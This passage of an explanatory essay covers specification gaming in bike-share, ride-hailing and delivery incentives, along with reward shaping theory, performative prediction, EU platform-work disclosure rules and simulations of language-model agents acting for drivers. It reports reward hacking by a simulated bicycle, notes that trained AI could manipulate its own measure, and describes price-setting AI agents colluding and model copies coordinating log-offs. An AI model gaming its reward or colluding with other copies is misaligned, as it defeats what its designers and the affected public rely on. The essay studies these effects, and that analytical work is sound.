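But a high price can hurt people who cannot cut back. Someone who needs 2 kWh for heating or medical equipment would pay £6.50 for the hour instead of 50p. The supplier could soften this by giving every household the same £6 credit for each event, whatever it had used before. An average household that changed nothing would then pay its usual 50p, and one that saved 1 kWh would be £3.25 better off. This would give everyone a fixed baseline of 2 kWh that nobody could inflate. However, small households would gain at the expense of large ones, and some families would pay more than they do now even though their usage had not changed.

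## What kind of specification failure this is

Station flippers and drivers who log off together follow the written rules but produce a result the designers did not want. Computer programs can do the same. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

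### The bicycle that rode in circles

An early example closely resembles station flipping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward whenever it moved towards the goal and circling back without a penalty.

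Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and gives a simpler version with numbers. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and any other step, forward or back, loses 1 point. The table shows what happens if the designer adds 3 points for each step forward.

| Added reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
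|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for a step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 for a step forward, −3 for a step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, the bicycle earns 106 points by riding straight from the far end of the row to the goal. But it can earn one more point each time it steps forward and back before finishing, so it always gains by putting off the goal again. With the penalty, each detour loses the bicycle 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

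### Which rewards are safe to add

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as a measure of how close the bicycle is to the goal. The added reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ must then be

γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the added reward is just the change in potential. In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

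Over a ride of *n* steps, the potentials in between cancel, and the added rewards are worth

γⁿ × Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The starting potential is the same whatever the bicycle does next. The final potential doesn't favour any plan either, because without discounting every ride must end at the same goal, and with discounting the final potential is multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero on an endless ride. The added rewards therefore change the value of every plan by the same amount, so they don't change which plan is best.

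Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who know certain things about how their environment works. Other rewards can still be harmless in a particular case. If the bonus for a step forward were 1.5 points, with no penalty for a step back, going forward and back would lose half a point, so the bicycle would head for the goal.

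For Bike Angels, a natural potential is the negative of the expected number of failures across all stations. Paying riders for the change in this potential gives the signed, up-to-date payment described earlier, under which a crew's round trip earns nothing. Lyft's scheme breaks the rule in two ways. It doesn't charge for harmful trips, the same omission that led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles. It also freezes the scores, so the payment reflects an old count rather than the difference in potential before and after the ride.

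The theorem does not fit bike-share perfectly, because Ng and colleagues wanted added rewards to leave the best behaviour unchanged, while Lyft wants to change what riders do. A payment for the change in potential can still do this, because riders can leave the system in different final states, whereas the bicycle always ends in the same state when it reaches its goal. A rider can take one trip and go home, and is paid more if the trip leaves the stations better stocked.

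Changing prices cause a further difficulty. *Calculus on MDPs* notes that potentials may also depend on time, but a designer who allows this must also reward waiting. For example, when the trolley deposit rises from $1 to $4, a well-timed round trip gains $3, not counting the effort of pushing the trolley. To make the trip no better than doing nothing, the store would have to pay the same $3 to someone who left the trolley in the bay. Stores don't do this, so the round trip remains worthwhile.

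### The algorithm in the designer's place

In the bicycle experiment, the algorithm exploited a reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had set. In Bike Angels, the algorithm sets the rewards and riders exploit them. The algorithm can still do its job correctly, as it did at Broadway, where the scores matched the forecasts for the bikes that were there when the app calculated them. The error was in treating the way people ride as fixed, when the scores could change it.

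The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this point about government policy in 1976. According to the Lucas critique, a pattern in past data partly reflects how people behaved under the policy then in force, so it may not hold under a new policy. Suppose an airport has had flat fares for years. Whenever the app showed only ten drivers online, passengers waited a long time, because only ten were available. The platform therefore starts adding a surge when the count falls to ten. Drivers now have a reason to make it look as if only ten are available when there are 30, so a low count no longer reliably means that drivers are scarce.

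Lucas's remedy was to model whatever stays the same when the policy changes, such as what people want and what they give up by choosing each option. The game between two drivers who can log off is a small model of this kind. The critique alone would have given the platform reason to distrust its old records, but no way to predict a log-off or how many drivers would join one.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

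Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such breakdowns into four types. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Type | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest values also picks out the largest errors | The ten stations with the worst forecast shortages include some whose forecasts are simply too high |
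| Extremal | The measure reaches values where the old relationship does not hold | A fare of $12 brings more drivers than $10, but at $40 they find no riders |
| Causal | The operator's own action changes the relationship | Vans fill a busy station every night, so a full station no longer means low demand |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal acts on the measure | Riders empty a station to raise its score |

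The adversarial type includes cobra effects, named after a doubtful story about snake breeding. In a cobra effect, an incentive leads people to raise the measure through a cause that the designer had ignored or assumed to be constant. Drivers going offline is one such cause. Before surge pricing, they switched off their apps to eat or go home, and the platform could safely treat this as noise.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal version, in which people select favourable cases instead of creating them. The Philadelphia companies that seemed to offer reductions on cool days after hot ones fit this description, because they could profit from baseline errors without using extra power. The Takoma Park resident who sent Waze false reports belongs to another adversarial group, because he had his own reasons to mislead the app and nobody was paying him.

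These distinctions help operators choose a remedy. An operator can correct for regressional errors by trusting extreme forecasts less, but this would not stop a crew from emptying a station. The types do not indicate how large an effect will be. For example, a log-off by one driver and a log-off by 20 are the same type.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage from Goodhart's law depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal. Past records may be a poor guide to how common the errors will be when people can create them. Before flipping began, it may have been a rare accident for a station to look desperately short of bikes while dozens stood a block away, but a crew could then produce this situation every 15 minutes.

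### One person's best reply

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on some features. "Contestant" knows the rule and can spend money or effort to change those features. Contestant wants to be accepted while spending as little as possible. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved before making any changes. In the paper's main example, a school uses the number of books at home to predict success, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

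A similar problem arises if a bike-share company wants to label a station "short" only when it would have eight bikes or fewer without interference. Suppose one rider at each station gains $4 if the label appears, and removing each bike takes effort worth 50 cents to the rider. The rider will remove up to seven bikes. If the company applies the label at eight bikes or fewer, riders will bring every station that has between nine and 15 bikes down to eight.

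The company can allow for this by applying the label only at one bike or fewer. A rider at a station with eight bikes will then remove seven to get the label. At a station with nine, removing eight would take as much effort as the label is worth, so the rider removes none. Every label is now correct. When the effort rises by a fixed amount per bike, as it does here, Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy.

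The model is useful because it separates a station's true state from the one that riders create. But Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, which makes more sense for books than for bikes. Unread books do little harm, whereas the company can label every station correctly only if riders take bikes from stations that were already short of them.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for more complicated costs, even a roughly optimal rule can be too hard to compute in a reasonable time, under a standard assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no fast method can always find even a rule that beats small variations on it. These are worst-case results, so a company can still compare a handful of thresholds. But they suggest that it can't count on software to find an ungameable rule when people have many ways to respond.

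Strategic classification also leaves out coordination, because it treats each person's result as depending only on that person's own features, while a surge fare depends on what all the riders and drivers do. In the earlier example with 40 requests and 30 drivers, one driver logging off raises the surge by only 25 cents, but 20 drivers logging off together raise it by $5. A model of each driver's separate response to the fare would therefore show little risk of manipulation.

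### What a group can do to the data

In the standard model of algorithmic collective action, described in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a certain share of users agree on how to alter their data before a platform trains on it. Researchers then ask how far a group of that size can steer the result. Collectors who hide trolleys every Friday so that the store's program learns to predict a shortage are such a group.

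*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) studies several groups with different sizes, strategies and aims. It derives limits on each group's influence that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. This model fits real campaigns better than one that assumes a single united group. #DeclineNow, for instance, shared its market with drivers who thought its $7 minimum made no sense.

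These models take the group's size as given, whereas the #DeclineNow moderators had to work to keep their group together. The models also deal with systems that learn from altered data. The drivers at Reagan National did not need the algorithm to learn anything, because the fare responded within minutes to the number of drivers online.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) model how a whole population responds to a rule, without saying how each person decides. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a rule with settings θ is in use. They measure the rule by its average loss on that data, not on the data its designer started with.

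A rule can be good in two senses. It is stable if no other rule would do better on the data this rule produces. It is optimal if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data it produces itself.

Suppose a bike-share company can pay $1 or $2 for each bike brought to a station. Riders bring half of the missing bikes at $1 and all of them at $2. Each bike still missing costs the company $5 in lost business. At $1, the station is short of 20 bikes each morning. At $2, the payment also attracts a crew that removes another 20 bikes and then returns them. The table shows the daily cost that the company would calculate from its records at each rate.

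| Rate | Calculated from mornings when it paid $1 | Calculated from mornings when it paid $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $60 | $120 |
| $2 | $40 | $80 |

While the company pays $1, it spends $60 a day and estimates from its records that paying $2 would cost only $40. When it switches, the crew turns up and the company spends $80, but it estimates from its new records that going back to $1 would cost $120. A company that regularly recalculates the best rate from its latest records will therefore move to $2 and stay there, which makes $2 the stable rate even though $1 is optimal.

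Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated recalculation leads to a stable rule close to the optimal one. One condition is that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in behaviour. Groups can violate this condition. In the two-driver game with 1.5 customers, a few cents either side of the $6 threshold for the maximum surge can decide whether any driver logs off. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable rule can be the worst one available, even when people react only slightly.

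The difference between a stable rule and an optimal one also affects what a company can check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can show a rule is stable using only that rule and the data collected under it, but to show the rule is optimal, it has to know how people would behave under every other rule. The bike-share company can therefore discover its mistake only by trying $1 again.

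Even then it may not see the old behaviour. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic model has no memory, so people respond to each rule as if it were the first. A crew that has learned to work together at $2 may carry on at $1, at least for a while. The survey describes extended models that allow for this history.

"Optimal" also depends on what the company counts as a loss. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast of bike shortages affects its own accuracy. Suppose the share of busy mornings on which a station runs out of bikes is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the station then runs out on 72.2% of those mornings. But a forecast of 75% has the smallest average squared error, even though the station then runs out on only 72.5% of them. The exaggerated forecast has a smaller error because it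 makes shortages slightly more common and therefore easier to predict. An operator that judged forecasts only by their accuracy would therefore favor forecasts that cause shortages.

Performative prediction covers more than gaming. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road until it is no longer the fastest, though nobody is manipulating the app. This breadth is a weakness here because *D*(θ) describes only the data that appear. When drivers log off in a car park, they disappear from the data, and the model alone is not enough to distinguish this from a real shortage of drivers.

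### Learning from gamed data

Many platforms regularly update their forecasts from recent records. If those records include false demand from gaming, the updated forecast can increase the rewards for gaming, and further gaming then adds more false demand to the records.

Suppose that 40 people really want to rent a bike at a station each morning. The company pays more for bringing bikes there when it forecasts more rentals, and a crew responds by making one extra rental for every two in the forecast. If the next forecast equals the latest number of rentals, then

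next forecast = 40 + 0.5 × current forecast.

The forecast starts at 40, rises to 60, 70 and 75, and settles at 80. It then exactly matches the number of rentals, but the crew makes half of them. Checking forecasts against results would reveal nothing wrong. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable.

If the crew made at least one extra rental for each rental in the forecast, the forecast would keep rising until the crew ran out of time or bikes. A forecast that averaged several weeks of records would stay too high after the crew left, until those weeks dropped out of the average. In the meantime, the company would pay honest riders to bring bikes that nobody wanted.

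*Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes estimating how behaviour changes with the rule, then choosing the rule that should do best given that estimate. To make the estimate, the company would need records from different reward levels. In this example, removing the reward for a few mornings would probably show that half of the demand depended on it.

### Putting people into the specification

Designers can use the formal models to choose a better rule once it is clear what people might do and what the system is for. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the specification also has to settle those matters. A technical specification covers a system's surroundings, sensors, possible actions, internal model and objective. They want it to also include whom the system serves, who is responsible for it and how people can challenge it. Before calling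 a system safe, its developers should ask whether people could manipulate it or behave strategically around it.

On this view, the user dissatisfaction function was only part of Bike Angels' specification. The rest included the free rides in members' passes, the short walk between stations and the riders who needed money for rent. These all affected whether flipping would pay, but none of them appeared in the algorithm's objective.

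*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback that help to locate the failure. In control feedback, a system reacts to current conditions, as when an app raises the score of an empty station. In behavioural feedback, the system changes its own rule based on experience. Exo-feedback refers to changes the system causes in the world around it, such as the formation of a crew of flippers. The paper associates reward hacking mainly with the system's own learning and Goodhart's law with exo-feedback, which matches the distinction between the circling bicycle and the human cases.

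People can violate a system's assumptions without gaming it. Gilbert and colleagues cite South Australia's 2016 blackout, when extreme weather and a drop in wind power led the grid to automatically draw electricity from neighbouring Victoria. This overloaded the connection between the two states, and the South Australian grid failed completely. Gilbert and colleagues put much of the blame on electricity companies that did not behave as the system's designers had expected.

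Their proposed remedy is a Reward Report, a document in which designers record what a system optimizes, what they assume about its surroundings and which alternatives they rejected. They update it as the system and its surroundings change. A report on the original Bike Angels could have recorded the assumption that riders would not move bikes to change the scores, which was reasonable when the labels were fixed. When Motivate switched to live data in 2017, whoever updated the report would have had a chance to question that assumption.

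Dobbe and colleagues also want people to have exit, a real chance to leave the system, and voice, a way to raise objections that can change it. DoorDash drivers could influence the pay for a $3.50 order by refusing it, but they could not tell the company through a refusal that they thought the minimum should be $7. They had to say so in a Facebook group and to reporters.

The argument gives good reasons to look beyond the algorithm when diagnosing a failure, but it does not give a formula for setting a bike's reward or a driver's surge pay. Consulting more people can also reveal a conflict without resolving it, since flippers want higher scores while other members want bikes to stay where they are. Dobbe and colleagues accept this and call for deliberation because they do not think mathematics alone can settle such choices.

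### Where the comparison with machines fails

The simulated bicycle had no interests outside its reward, so changing the reward left no unmet need. The drivers at Reagan National said they logged off because their pay no longer covered their expenses. A freeze period might have stopped the log-offs, but the drivers would still have had those expenses and could have responded by refusing short trips, striking or leaving. Someone who closes a loophole that people use therefore also has to consider how they will try to meet the same need next.

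People can also understand what a designer wants and decide not to do it. Flippers knew that Lyft wanted them to relieve shortages, whereas the bicycle program had only its rewards to go on. An AI system can in principle come closer to what the flippers did by actively manipulating the measure it is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgement, treats such manipulation as a separate danger. The models it studied were not capable of this, and the paper warns that its results might not apply to models that are.

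People understand requests, so a designer can change their behaviour without changing the reward. After Lyft emailed a warning, several flippers changed their behaviour within days, though only for a while. The bicycle program would have kept circling until someone changed its rewards or training.

Most people also do not take every profit that a rule allows. Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant always makes the best reply. If Bike Angels did the same, far more of them would have become flippers than the few who did. Many probably never noticed the opportunity or had better things to do, and some may have thought flipping was unfair. A model that leaves out these reasons will overestimate how many people will game a new scheme, though a small group can be enough to empty a station.

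Finally, an operator can ask people what they are doing. Flippers and airport drivers both explained their methods to journalists. Years of trip records would show bikes going back and forth between Broadway and Seventh Avenue, but not that one of the riders was an actor earning money for rent. People may lie or hide a profitable method, so their answers need checking. But people can also negotiate, so a platform can offer drivers a higher base fare if they stop the log-offs. In the two-driver game, a high enough base fare can by itself remove the reason to log off.

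## Disclosing the rules to people, and to AI agents acting for them

Uber does not publish its surge formula, and Gojek ranked its drivers by undisclosed rules. This secrecy may prevent some gaming, since a driver who doesn't know that logging off raises the fare won't log off to raise it. But a new European Union law requires platforms to explain their automated decisions to the people who work through them. Whether this leads to more gaming depends partly on how much gaming the secrecy was preventing.

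### What secrecy hides, and from whom

Wang and Fielbaum (2026) observe in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* that the models of surge gaming assume drivers know the rule. Drivers who haven't been told the rule can still learn much of it by experiment, especially in groups. In the earlier example with 40 requests and 30 drivers, one driver logging off raises the surge by 25 cents, while 20 logging off together raise it by $5. If the surge also varies by about $1 for other reasons, a driver testing alone would have to log off about 64 times to see the average effect clearly. The group would see it on the first try. Secrecy therefore works better against individuals than against groups, even though groups can move the fare much further.

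Research that Wang and Fielbaum review shows that drivers try to work out hidden rules. Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021) describe Uber drivers inferring from their own experience how the company matches them with passengers. Möhlmann and colleagues (2023) describe how drivers test explanations and keep the ones that seem to hold. But these guesses leave a lot unexplained. Rao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million posts on driver forums and found that drivers most wanted companies to disclose their rules on pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch.

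Wrong guesses can hurt the company too. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) study strategic classification when people have to guess the rule that will judge them, and call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. The bike-share company in the earlier example could lose accuracy this way when it labels stations as short of bikes. It sets the threshold at one bike instead of eight to allow for the seven that riders will remove, but this works only if riders know the threshold.

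If the company hides the threshold and riders guess that it is four, they stop removing bikes once a station is down to four. Every station that started with between two and eight bikes then ends up with two, three or four, which is too many to be labeled short, so the company overlooks stations that are short. Secrecy would work if riders did not react, because the company could then set the threshold at eight. It fails when riders know there is a threshold but know too little about it to react as the company expects.

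Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. Shao and colleagues (2025) show that hiding a rule can also backfire when the company keeps revising it as new cases arrive. Wang and colleagues (2023) find that disclosing an algorithm to strategic users often benefits the company, though not necessarily the users.

Secrecy can also harm honest workers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Drivers who knew how much one refusal counted against them could at least judge whether a ride was worth the risk. Hidden rules can also be unlawful. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts, which gave workers less access to shifts after they missed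 one, even if they had been ill or on strike.

A company has less need to keep its rule secret if the rule gives people no reason to game it. Ma and colleagues (2022) designed a public pricing rule for ride-hailing under which no driver gains by refusing a trip if the others accept theirs. How a company explains such a rule still matters. Gonczarowski and colleagues (2023) found that people act differently under the same rule depending on how it was described to them.

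### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to improve working conditions for the about 43 million people in the EU who get work through apps. Wang and Fielbaum summarize Article 9 as requiring a platform to tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions, how much each one matters and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. The duty covers pay and task pricing. They cite a legal analysis by Rosin and Parviainen (2025), who conclude that companies must disclose parameters and logic but not formulas.

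On that reading, a ride-hailing company could comply by explaining that its fares depend mainly on requests and the number of drivers online, and that a driver who goes offline is no longer counted. It could keep the exact amounts secret, including the maximum surge, but it would confirm the one fact that drivers in an airport car park need in order to raise fares by going offline together.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive also entitles workers to human review of important decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli add that platforms must give workers a private channel to communicate and organize. Drivers would then have an explanation of the rules and a place to discuss how to respond, which could help them bargain openly but also arrange to log off together.

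Another part of the directive may reduce the motive for gaming. Under it, people count as employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A driver paid by the hour gains much less from a surge than one paid a share of each fare.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions also fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws.

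The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, and their count did not include Lithuania. Eight countries, including Denmark and Germany, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had called on the government to present one in time. Late countries risk fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

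It is too early to observe how workers respond to an Article 9 explanation because the national laws are either very new or not yet in place. The closest evidence comes from a change Lyft made in the United States and from a simulation.

### Lyft shows drivers how it divides the fare

In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If a driver's share fell short, Lyft paid the difference. It also began showing drivers how it had divided each fare. Before that, drivers saw only their own pay for each ride and a weekly summary of what passengers had paid.

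Lyft made both changes in its major markets first and in the rest of the country three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses this delay as a natural experiment. Lyft supplied records of about 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which is a major market, and in two neighbouring markets, but did not pay for the research. The main analysis follows 75,482 drivers over 25 weeks. Once a driver finished a trip in Los Angeles, the new scheme covered all of that driver's later trips, wherever they took place.

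Drivers who went to Los Angeles may have been more active than others to begin with. To allow for this, Li and colleagues made four comparisons:

| Comparison | Drivers | Rise in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers based in or near Los Angeles, against similar drivers who had not yet joined | 55,219 | 33.3% |
| Drivers working just inside the Los Angeles boundary, against drivers just outside it | 9,040 | 19.4% |
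| Drivers who joined, against their own records a year earlier | 5,055 | 21.7% |
| Drivers who had worked only in Los Angeles and joined in the first week, against their own records a year earlier | 1,335 | 8.6% |

The effect was largest at first, then shrank but did not disappear. Part of the early rise may come from the method, because a driver could join only by making a trip. Everyone who joined therefore had some work that week, while a driver in the first comparison's control group might have had none. "Hours" counts only the time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, not time spent waiting, so it can rise when drivers are busier, even if they don't work longer days.

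Lyft introduced the guarantee and the disclosure together, so their effects can't be fully separated. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of disclosure by looking at drivers who had received more than 70% in every earlier week and so had little to gain from the guarantee. Their hours rose by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for everyone else. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure had its own effect. But drivers who have never had a bad week may still value insurance against one, so some of the 30.7% could come from the guarantee.

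Their evidence of strategic behaviour consists of four changes among drivers who joined:

- the time between a passenger's request and the pick-up rose by about 2%
- the rate at which drivers cancelled trips they had accepted rose by 0.6%
- the share of trips that began in peak hours rose by 7%
- the share that began in areas with above-median demand rose by 17%

Li and colleagues suggest that drivers became choosier once they could see their share of each fare. However, the records contain only accepted trips, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals. Platforms also usually pay drivers to work in busy places at busy times. Passengers in the busiest areas waited about 3% less after the change, which is hard to reconcile with widespread gaming there.

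The four figures may partly reflect how often people drove. They cover every driver in every week, and the calculation appears to count weeks without any trips as zero. A driver who makes 40% of trips in peak hours and works 10 weeks out of 20 would then have an average of 20%. If the same driver works 12 weeks, the average rises to 24%, even though the driver still makes 40% of trips in peak hours. Drivers did work more after joining, so this alone could have raised all four figures.

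Lyft's disclosure also differs from what Article 9 covers. A driver can now see that Lyft kept $9 of a $30 fare, but not why the fare was $30 or whether it would have been higher with fewer drivers online. The study is good evidence that a pay guarantee combined with openness about pay did not drive workers away, but it provides little evidence about how they would use the pricing rule if they knew it.

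### Drivers who give the rules to a language model

A driver can paste a plain-language explanation of the rules into an AI assistant and ask what to do. Wang and Fielbaum simulated a market in which drivers leave every decision to such an assistant. They studied rebalancing offers, which pay idle drivers to move to another zone, not surge gaming.

A language model decided for each driver whether to accept a passenger, accept a rebalancing offer or drive to another zone unpaid. Its only objective was to maximize that driver's net income. It always received current fares, recent requests and the number of idle drivers. In half of the cases it also received six paragraphs explaining the platform's rules, which Wang and Fielbaum wrote to match the level of detail in Article 9.

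The researchers compared two ways of choosing where to send drivers. A reactive policy counts the passengers each zone has just lost because no driver was available, then offers to pay one driver to go there for each lost passenger. A forecast-based policy predicts requests for the next half hour and makes an offer only if the expected extra commission exceeds the payment.

The payments are the same under both. In the city simulation, fares start at $4.32 a kilometre and rise with the share of requests that have no driver, up to double that rate. An offer pays a driver a quarter of the destination's rate for each kilometre driven to get there. If a zone has 40 requests and 30 drivers, its rate is $5.40, so a driver who moves three kilometres to reach it receives $4.05 and spends 69 cents on driving.

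The first simulation had three zones and ten drivers. Wang and Fielbaum ran it with two language models, TypeSafe AI's Jev and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. When the drivers had the rules, they earned more and served more passengers in every case. Under the reactive policy, the platform's profit rose with Haiku but fell with Jev.

The difference came from unpaid moves. The reactive policy works poorly in such a small market, and the platform earned most when each driver made about ten unpaid moves, which helped compensate for the policy's weakness. Once they had the rules, Haiku's drivers cut their unpaid moves from 15 to 11, close to the best number, while Jev's cut theirs from nine to five, well below it. The effect of publishing a rule can therefore depend on which AI model the drivers use.

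The second simulation had 500 drivers in Manhattan, all run by Jev, and 52,461 requests sampled from a day of taxi records in March 2016. Drivers declined about 80% of the offers without the rules and about 25% with them.

| Policy | Offers accepted without the rules | Offers accepted with the rules | Platform's daily profit without the rules | Platform's daily profit with the rules | Change in each driver's daily income |
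|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 22% | 75% | $148,040 | $142,620 | −$2.80 |
| Forecast-based | 19% | 73% | $150,960 | $151,290 | +$4.70 |

Disclosure cost the platform 3.7% of its profit under the reactive policy and almost nothing under the other policy. Before disclosure, drivers often turned down an offer and then moved unpaid to places where the platform wanted drivers under the reactive policy. Declining left them free to take a passenger on the way. After disclosure they accepted the offers, which cost the platform an extra $3,430 a day, while its commission fell by $1,990.

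Much of that money was wasted. Almost half of the extra payments came after 8 p.m., when the reactive policy was still sending drivers to replace those missing during the evening rush. By the time they arrived, few passengers were left. The drivers went where the platform asked them to, so the waste came from the policy and not from gaming. Secrecy had reduced this waste by leading drivers to refuse such trips.

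It is less clear that the drivers used the rules to their own advantage. Under the reactive policy, they earned slightly less. In a version where Jev controlled only 100 drivers and the other 400 obeyed every instruction, disclosure cut the income of the 100 by $13.70 a day. Jev had correctly answered every question in a test of what the rules meant, but finding the best response to a rule is harder than understanding it.

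The wording may also have encouraged drivers to accept offers. The explanation included the claim that an offer "always pays more than the drive costs", which is true but leaves out the passengers a driver might miss on the way. A real company could comply with Article 9 without such a sentence, or could word its explanation to make drivers more obedient.

The simulation did not test the kind of gaming that disclosure seems most likely to help. Drivers were told in the explanation that fewer available drivers meant higher fares, but they could not go offline, so they could not stage a log-off. They remembered only a short history of their own recent actions and the market, so they could not learn over several days that acting together paid. Passengers also did not react to prices. Wang and Fielbaum suggest that their results give a lower bound on learned collusion, but without log-offs or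 lasting memory, the simulation barely tested it.

### When many drivers use the same agent

In the Manhattan simulation, an AI agent was worth most to a driver when few others had one. Under the forecast-based policy, agents raised their drivers' income by $87 to $90 a day when 100 drivers used them, but only by $51 to $56 when all 500 did. These gains are measured against a market where every driver obeys the platform. Drivers with agents earned more mainly by leaving quiet zones, where obedient drivers sat and waited. They served passengers who would otherwise have found no car. Drivers without agents also gained a little.

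Under the reactive policy, agents mostly took fares from other drivers. When 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers had agents, those drivers gained $6 to $21 a day, while drivers without agents each lost about $3 to $7. When all 500 had agents, no driver gained more than $3.

Agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in theory that people who rely on one algorithm make correlated errors. Wang and Fielbaum measured how often drivers in the same zone made the same move at the same time, beyond what chance would produce. Over the whole day the excess was small, at about 2 percentage points without the rules and 4 to 5 with them. At 8 p.m. it rose from about 9 points to about 19 under the reactive policy and 23 under the forecast-based one, partly because drivers moved more in the evening. The matching moves did not hurt the platform overall, since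 the case with the most of them also had the highest profit.

Drivers would find it easier to coordinate a log-off if their AI agents made similar decisions. In the two-driver game with 1.5 customers and a $10 maximum surge, a driver needs to be more than one-third confident that the other will join in. If both drivers know that the same model is running both phones with the same instructions, they have good reason to be that confident without exchanging a message.

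A $5 surge cap that stops two self-interested people from logging off might not stop two copies of one AI agent, depending on how the agent reasons. An agent that treats the other driver's choice as fixed will stay online, because that pays more whatever the other driver does. An agent that expects its copy to reach the same conclusion will log off, because both logging off pays $11.25 and both staying online pays $7.50.

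The closest experimental evidence comes from AI agents that set prices for competing sellers. According to Wang and Fielbaum, Fish and colleagues (2024) found that agents run by GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level when they kept notes from one period to the next. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available in 2026. But a seller's agent controls its own price, whereas a driver's agent can raise the fare noticeably only if many others go offline too. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that language models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination, which suggests that agents may need help to coordinate a log-off.

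A shared minimum price would be easier for assistants to maintain. In the earlier #DeclineNow example, an order had a 23% chance of reaching $7 if 90% of drivers held out for it. If 99% used an assistant that refused anything lower, the chance would be 87%, and moderators would not have to suspend drivers for doubting the plan. But an assistant that maximizes its own driver's income would accept $6.75, because if it declined, DoorDash would offer the higher price to another driver. The plan would hold only if all drivers chose the same minimum or the assistant's maker built one in.

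Drivers will probably not all have the same assistant. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Jev's decisions in the Manhattan simulation cost about 23 cents per thousand, but some assistants may be better than others. Wang and Fielbaum cite a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf, and people with stronger models consistently did better. Article 9 gives every driver on a platform the same explanation, but a driver with a weaker assistant, or none, may earn less from it.

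## Testing, enforcement and the dispute over whether gaming is wrong

A company that expects people, or their AI assistants, to look for loopholes can look for them first. The easiest kind to search for is a loop, a series of actions that leaves the system as it was but earns more than it costs.

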